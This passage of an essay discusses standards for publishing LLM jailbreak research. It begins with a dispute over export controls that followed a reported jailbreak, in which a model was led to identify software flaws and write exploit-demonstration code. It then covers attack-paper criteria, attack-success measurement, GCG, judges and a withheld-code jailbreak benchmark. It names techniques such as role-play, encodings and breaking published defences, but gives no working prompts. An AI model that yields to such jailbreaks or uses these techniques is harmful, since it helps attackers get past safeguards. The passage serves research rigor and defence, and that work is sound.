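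The administration and Anthropic agree that a jailbreak claim prompted the order, but they disagree about what the researchers had found. An administration official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, while Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report on Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

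Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who denied that it described a bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the model had repaired insecure code and that the researchers had then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. She argues that defenders do such work every day and that a model that refused to help would be less useful to them. CyberScoop reports that she was one of dozens of experts who signed an open letter against the controls, but by her account, she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

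Part of this disagreement is about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic says that its safeguards block some low-risk work as a precaution, and that the technique got around one of those blocks. That makes the technique a jailbreak in the usual sense, since the model gave help that Anthropic had configured it to refuse. But if weaker models could give the same help, the technique added no capability, and the finding would count as informational on Anthropic's scale. That scale is hardly a neutral test, because Anthropic published it after the dispute.

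The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A source close to the company replied that in its first call the government gave no details and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic disputes it.

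On the day of the order, Anthropic objected in a statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over them would essentially halt new releases by all the leading companies. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But if officials do treat narrow jailbreaks as grounds for withdrawal, even a finding that gives attackers nothing new could cause millions of people to lose access to a model.

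## What should an attack paper have to show to be published?

A higher publication standard could reduce some of these problems if researchers know it before they start a project and reviewers can apply it consistently. Some proposals concern what a paper finds, and others how carefully its authors measure it.

### Rando's criteria

In the ICLR Blogposts version of his post, Rando lists three things that a jailbreak paper at a main conference should do:

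- reveal a weakness in a model or defence that someone claims is robust;
- avoid iterating on known weaknesses, for example with another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request;
- explore a new threat model in new commercial systems, such as agents or models that also take images.

He adds that researchers should attack models trained to resist jailbreaks, using requests that the developers' policies forbid. Otherwise, he says, the findings probably won't carry over to other systems.

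Rando puts all three items under a single "should", with no "and" or "or" between them, so it is unclear whether a paper has to meet all of them. Requiring all three would be very strict. A paper that broke Circuit Breakers with ordinary text typed into a chatbot would fail because it has no new threat model, yet Rando gives a systematic bypass of Circuit Breakers as an example of good work. Accepting any one of the three would be too lenient for him. If a developer claims that a patch works and a slightly reworded attack gets through, the attack has broken a system that someone claims is robust, but Rando says papers on such attacks contribute very little.

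Rando most plausibly means that a paper must be more than a minor variation and must either break a system claimed to be robust or explore a new threat model. Reviewers applying this standard would still disagree about *The Attacker Moves Second*, which used known techniques to break twelve defences, because Rando identifies weaknesses by technique when he rules out new fictional scenarios but by the system attacked when he welcomes a break of Circuit Breakers. Reviewers could avoid this problem by asking whether the result changes a reasonable belief about a system that people use or build on.

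### Two reasons to study attacks

Rando and colleagues propose a different test. They see at least two valid reasons for attack research: to study real-world security weaknesses and to advance scientific understanding. They want authors to say which reason they have and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly.

A security paper could leave harm loosely defined if the danger is clear and immediate, but a scientific paper should preferably address a narrow, formally defined problem.

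This test would accept some papers that Rando's list might exclude. For example, a much faster search for strings that suppress refusals exploits a known weakness, but it would be a scientific advance if its inventors tested it on a well-defined problem. The test would still exclude many incremental papers, such as one that attacks a model few people use and defines harm vaguely, because it neither reveals an immediate danger nor answers a precise question.

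Authors can claim whichever purpose suits them, so reviewers would have to hold them to the one they choose. Reviewers would ask authors who is at risk and what an attacker gains if the paper is about security, or what result would have counted against the hypothesis if it is scientific.

### Requirements for measurement

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how researchers measure attacks and defences. The usual test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use only 40 or 50 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42 to 58 per cent, so a five-point gain could easily be due to chance.

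Small technical choices can also change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable set-ups, which differed in the formatting around each message, the characters the attack could use and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 71 to 85 per cent, but fell to 47 per cent when they left out the system prompt. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 25 per cent for particular attacks.

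They recommend that researchers:

- use a whole test set, or a fixed subset that others also use;
- document technical settings in detail;
- compare attacks at the same budget or the same success rate;
- use several judges, and read about 100 responses to check that the judges work on the new method;
- report separately on attacks that test one prompt and attacks that keep trying until something works.

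They also give arguments against their own position. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for each request, so larger test sets would slow research and make it harder for people with little computing power to enter the field. Fifty requests can be enough to show a large effect. Automated judges are imperfect, but they are improving and nothing else is practical at scale. Image generation also advanced quickly despite flawed measures of quality.

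The comparison with image generation isn't very reassuring, because nobody can see an improvement in worst-case robustness the way anyone can see that a picture is better.

The argument about the cost of a rule on uncertainty is stronger, but it applies mainly to small gains. Suppose researchers test two attacks on separate sets of requests and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They need about 90 requests per attack to detect a rise in success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, and about 1,560 to detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent. Testing both attacks on the same requests usually lowers these numbers, but detecting a small gain still takes a much larger test.

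### A short reporting standard

Later papers propose similar requirements. Nguyen and colleagues call for explicit definitions of success, equal response budgets and validated judges. They also want researchers to report how often a model eventually fails when someone repeats a request.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines attacks with adjustable settings, for which researchers often report only one configuration. That configuration may not be typical of the others, and they may break different requests. In tests of two families of attack on three models, the best single configuration's attack success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests broken by at least one configuration. The paper recommends reporting results across configurations as a minimum standard, which requires no new experiments if researchers have already tested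 them. But trying many configurations means making many attempts, so the combined figure needs to be compared with repeated plain requests.

A paper that claims to have a better attack could reasonably have to report:

1. its purpose, and the belief about a system or a scientific question that the result would change;
2. the exact target model, the date of the test, the technical settings and the reason for choosing that target;
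3. the definition of success, and the judge's error rates on the new attack and on each comparison attack;
4. the attempt budget and computing cost of every attack, with the same number of plain requests as a baseline;
5. the margin of error, and how the researchers chose the requests;
6. the results for every configuration they tested, and which requests each attack broke.

Reading 100 responses will reveal a badly broken judge, but it may miss a small error rate that matters a lot when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of failed responses, a random sample of 100 failures has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such mistake. For attacks that make many attempts, researchers could instead read the response that the judge counted as a success for each request, which is at most 150 responses for 150 requests. This would catch false successes, but not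 real ones that the judge missed.

A few confirmed successes and a precise description of the target would usually be enough for a paper that only proves that a weakness exists.

### Evidence without public attack code

Readers need evidence to check an attack paper's claims, but a working attack may also help criminals. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, tries to solve this problem in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

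The team tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. It sent each request in plain form and then in forms altered by known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The team implemented twelve and reported results for eleven, having dropped one because of a problem with the judge. The main measure is:

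resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. Three models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks.

MLCommons publishes its taxonomy of attacks, its scoring rules, its judge's error rates and an overall grade for each model. It withholds the names of the attacks, the altered requests, the code, and the judge's models and instructions. Besides the risk of misuse, it worries that developers could train on published material and improve their scores without making their models more robust. It reserves the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organisations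 has reviewed the attack code, a less independent check than an outside review.

The team also withholds each model's results for particular kinds of harm. At a member's suggestion, it agreed to publish such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and it cannot yet calculate margins that account for the judge's mistakes.

The judge's error rates show why auditors need access to the records. On a set of human-labelled responses, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones. If it made errors at the same rates in the benchmark itself, it would flag at least 37.9 per cent of responses as unsafe, even if the model were perfectly safe. The reported average under attack is about half that. Perhaps the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to judge, or the published rate has an unusual definition. Only someone with access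 to the records could find out.

Journals and conferences could adopt a similar arrangement for attack papers. For its 2027 security conference, USENIX encourages authors to give reviewers their code and data even if they cannot release them publicly, and accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release them. But other researchers then can't easily repeat the experiment unless someone stores the material and decides who may see it. Secrecy also makes little sense for an old attack that agents can rebuild from its description. *Jailbreak Foundry* acknowledges that automatic rebuilding may make misuse easier.

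### Alternatives to a new attack paper

A small variation on a known attack may be worth recording even if it is too minor for a paper. The researcher could add it to a shared benchmark, where software would run it against standard models alongside older attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* shows that this is technically possible, and MLCommons already accepts attacks submitted by the community.

The main obstacle is that researchers would get too little credit. Beyer and colleagues say that researchers often avoid shared toolkits because the tools are inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn, and that academia gives too little recognition for maintaining them. An entry in the MLCommons benchmark would bring even less recognition because the attacks are secret. MLCommons suggests that timestamped submissions could help preserve researchers' credit.

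A private vulnerability report suits a jailbreak that works on a commercial system in use. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX expected researchers to tell the responsible company as soon as they discovered a weakness, unless they had strong reasons to wait. The report reaches the people who can fix the problem, but other researchers learn nothing from it. It is also less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can patch every downloaded copy. A report should often come before a paper rather than replace it.

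A researcher could also replicate someone else's experiment, which requires much the same skills as testing a new variant and could correct a result that other people rely on. USENIX invited replications for 2026, including studies of why earlier results fail to replicate. Its call for 2027 lists "No Replication submissions" among the main changes, without explanation. That makes it harder for researchers to choose a replication over another new attack.

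### Three invented submissions

Suppose a conference receives three papers. The first team reports that a new role-play variation raises the ASR on a 2023 open model from 60 to 65 per cent, using 100 requests. The second team tests a defence that its inventors say reduces the ASR to 2 per cent, and adapts a known attack so that it succeeds on 80 of the same 100 requests. The third team repeats a well-known comparison in which attack A beat attack B by 20 points, gives both attacks the same budget, and finds B ahead by 15 points.

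| Submission | Rando's criteria | Purpose | Measurement | Sensible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play variation | Fails | Unclear | Too few requests | Benchmark entry |
| Break of a defence | Passes on a reasonable reading | Security, science or both | Easy to verify | Conference paper |
| Replication | Fails if read literally | Science | Needs great care | Paper, if people rely on the ranking |

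More data would not make the role-play paper worth publishing. A large enough test and a well-checked judge might prove that the gain is real, but researchers already know that role-play works on such models. The paper would have a stronger case if the variation succeeded on many requests where every older attack failed, or if it worked on a current model that resists other role-play attacks.

The paper on the broken defence needs less statistical work, because 80 successes are so far from the claimed 2 per cent. Reviewers would mainly have to check that the responses give real help and that the attack stays within the conditions under which the inventors claimed the defence was robust. For example, retraining the model would not refute a defence designed to stop people who can only send the model messages. The paper would be better if it also explained why the defence failed.

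Rando wrote his criteria for new attacks. Taken literally, they would exclude the replication, because it breaks no system that anyone claims is robust and explores no new threat model. Excluding it would be a mistake if developers use the ranking to choose attacks for their own tests. But the team would have to change one condition at a time to show what caused the reversal, and Nguyen and colleagues did not do this.

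### Objections to a higher standard

One objection is that reviewers cannot reliably predict which papers will be important. Colleagues told Rando that researchers are biased about their own work, and reviewers may be poor judges too. The standards above partly avoid this problem because they rely on facts reviewers can check, such as whether someone claimed a system was robust and whether older attacks had failed on it. The 2024 study of simple rewordings would have met these standards because of its results, even if it looked trivial as a proposal.

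It therefore seems safer to apply the standard to finished results than to project plans. But that would be too late to influence researchers before they spend months on a variant, as Rando wants to do. Reviewers would also still miss some small steps that later turn out to matter, as Krahmer's reuse of code snippets did for buffer overflows.

Strict rules about novelty could also shut out newcomers. Zhang argues that the threshold for novelty is already lower for attacks than for defences, so beginners may depend on attack papers for a first publication. Rando's criteria apply only to main conferences, which leaves room for smaller results at workshops. Newcomers could also test published defences or, at conferences that accept replications, repeat earlier experiments. Neither requires a new technique.

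Testing current models may be expensive, though the cost varies enormously between types of attack. Suppose a team sends 150 harmful requests with a new attack, with an old attack and with no attack, making 50 attempts at each, for a total of 22,500 responses. At 500 tokens per response (a token is a word or part of a word) and $10 per million tokens, the responses would cost about $113. With 1,560 requests, they would cost about $1,170. The attacking and judging models would add to this, but many university groups could afford it.

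GCG, an automated string search, needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) for each harmful request at its default settings. A test on 150 requests would take more than 38 million. GCG also needs access to the model's weights, so researchers cannot run it directly on a closed commercial model.

A reasonable compromise is to require tests on a current model only when a paper claims to have found a danger in current systems. Papers that study a scientific question could use a fixed open model that others can retest. Shared subsets of requests would reduce costs further. Beyer and colleagues point out that a team that saves money by choosing its own small sample raises costs for later teams, which have to rerun older attacks on that sample.

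### What conferences ask for now

There is little sign that conferences have adopted criteria like Rando's. USENIX comes closest. It lists jailbreaks among suitable topics for machine-learning submissions and asks for a threat model that covers the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, and how general and practical the attack is. It will reject papers outside the conference's scope without review. In its 2027 call, it also adds "scientific rigor" to its review criteria. But USENIX doesn't specifically require a new kind of weakness, equal budgets or a validated judge. It has also made the ethics appendix optional, though it still strongly encourages one.

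SaTML, the IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invites "novel attacks on machine learning", which leaves open what counts as novel. The 2027 *Call for Papers* for ACM ASIACCS discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning. This may reduce the number of papers its reviewers receive on variations of role-play jailbreaks, but it discourages papers that break a defence just as much.
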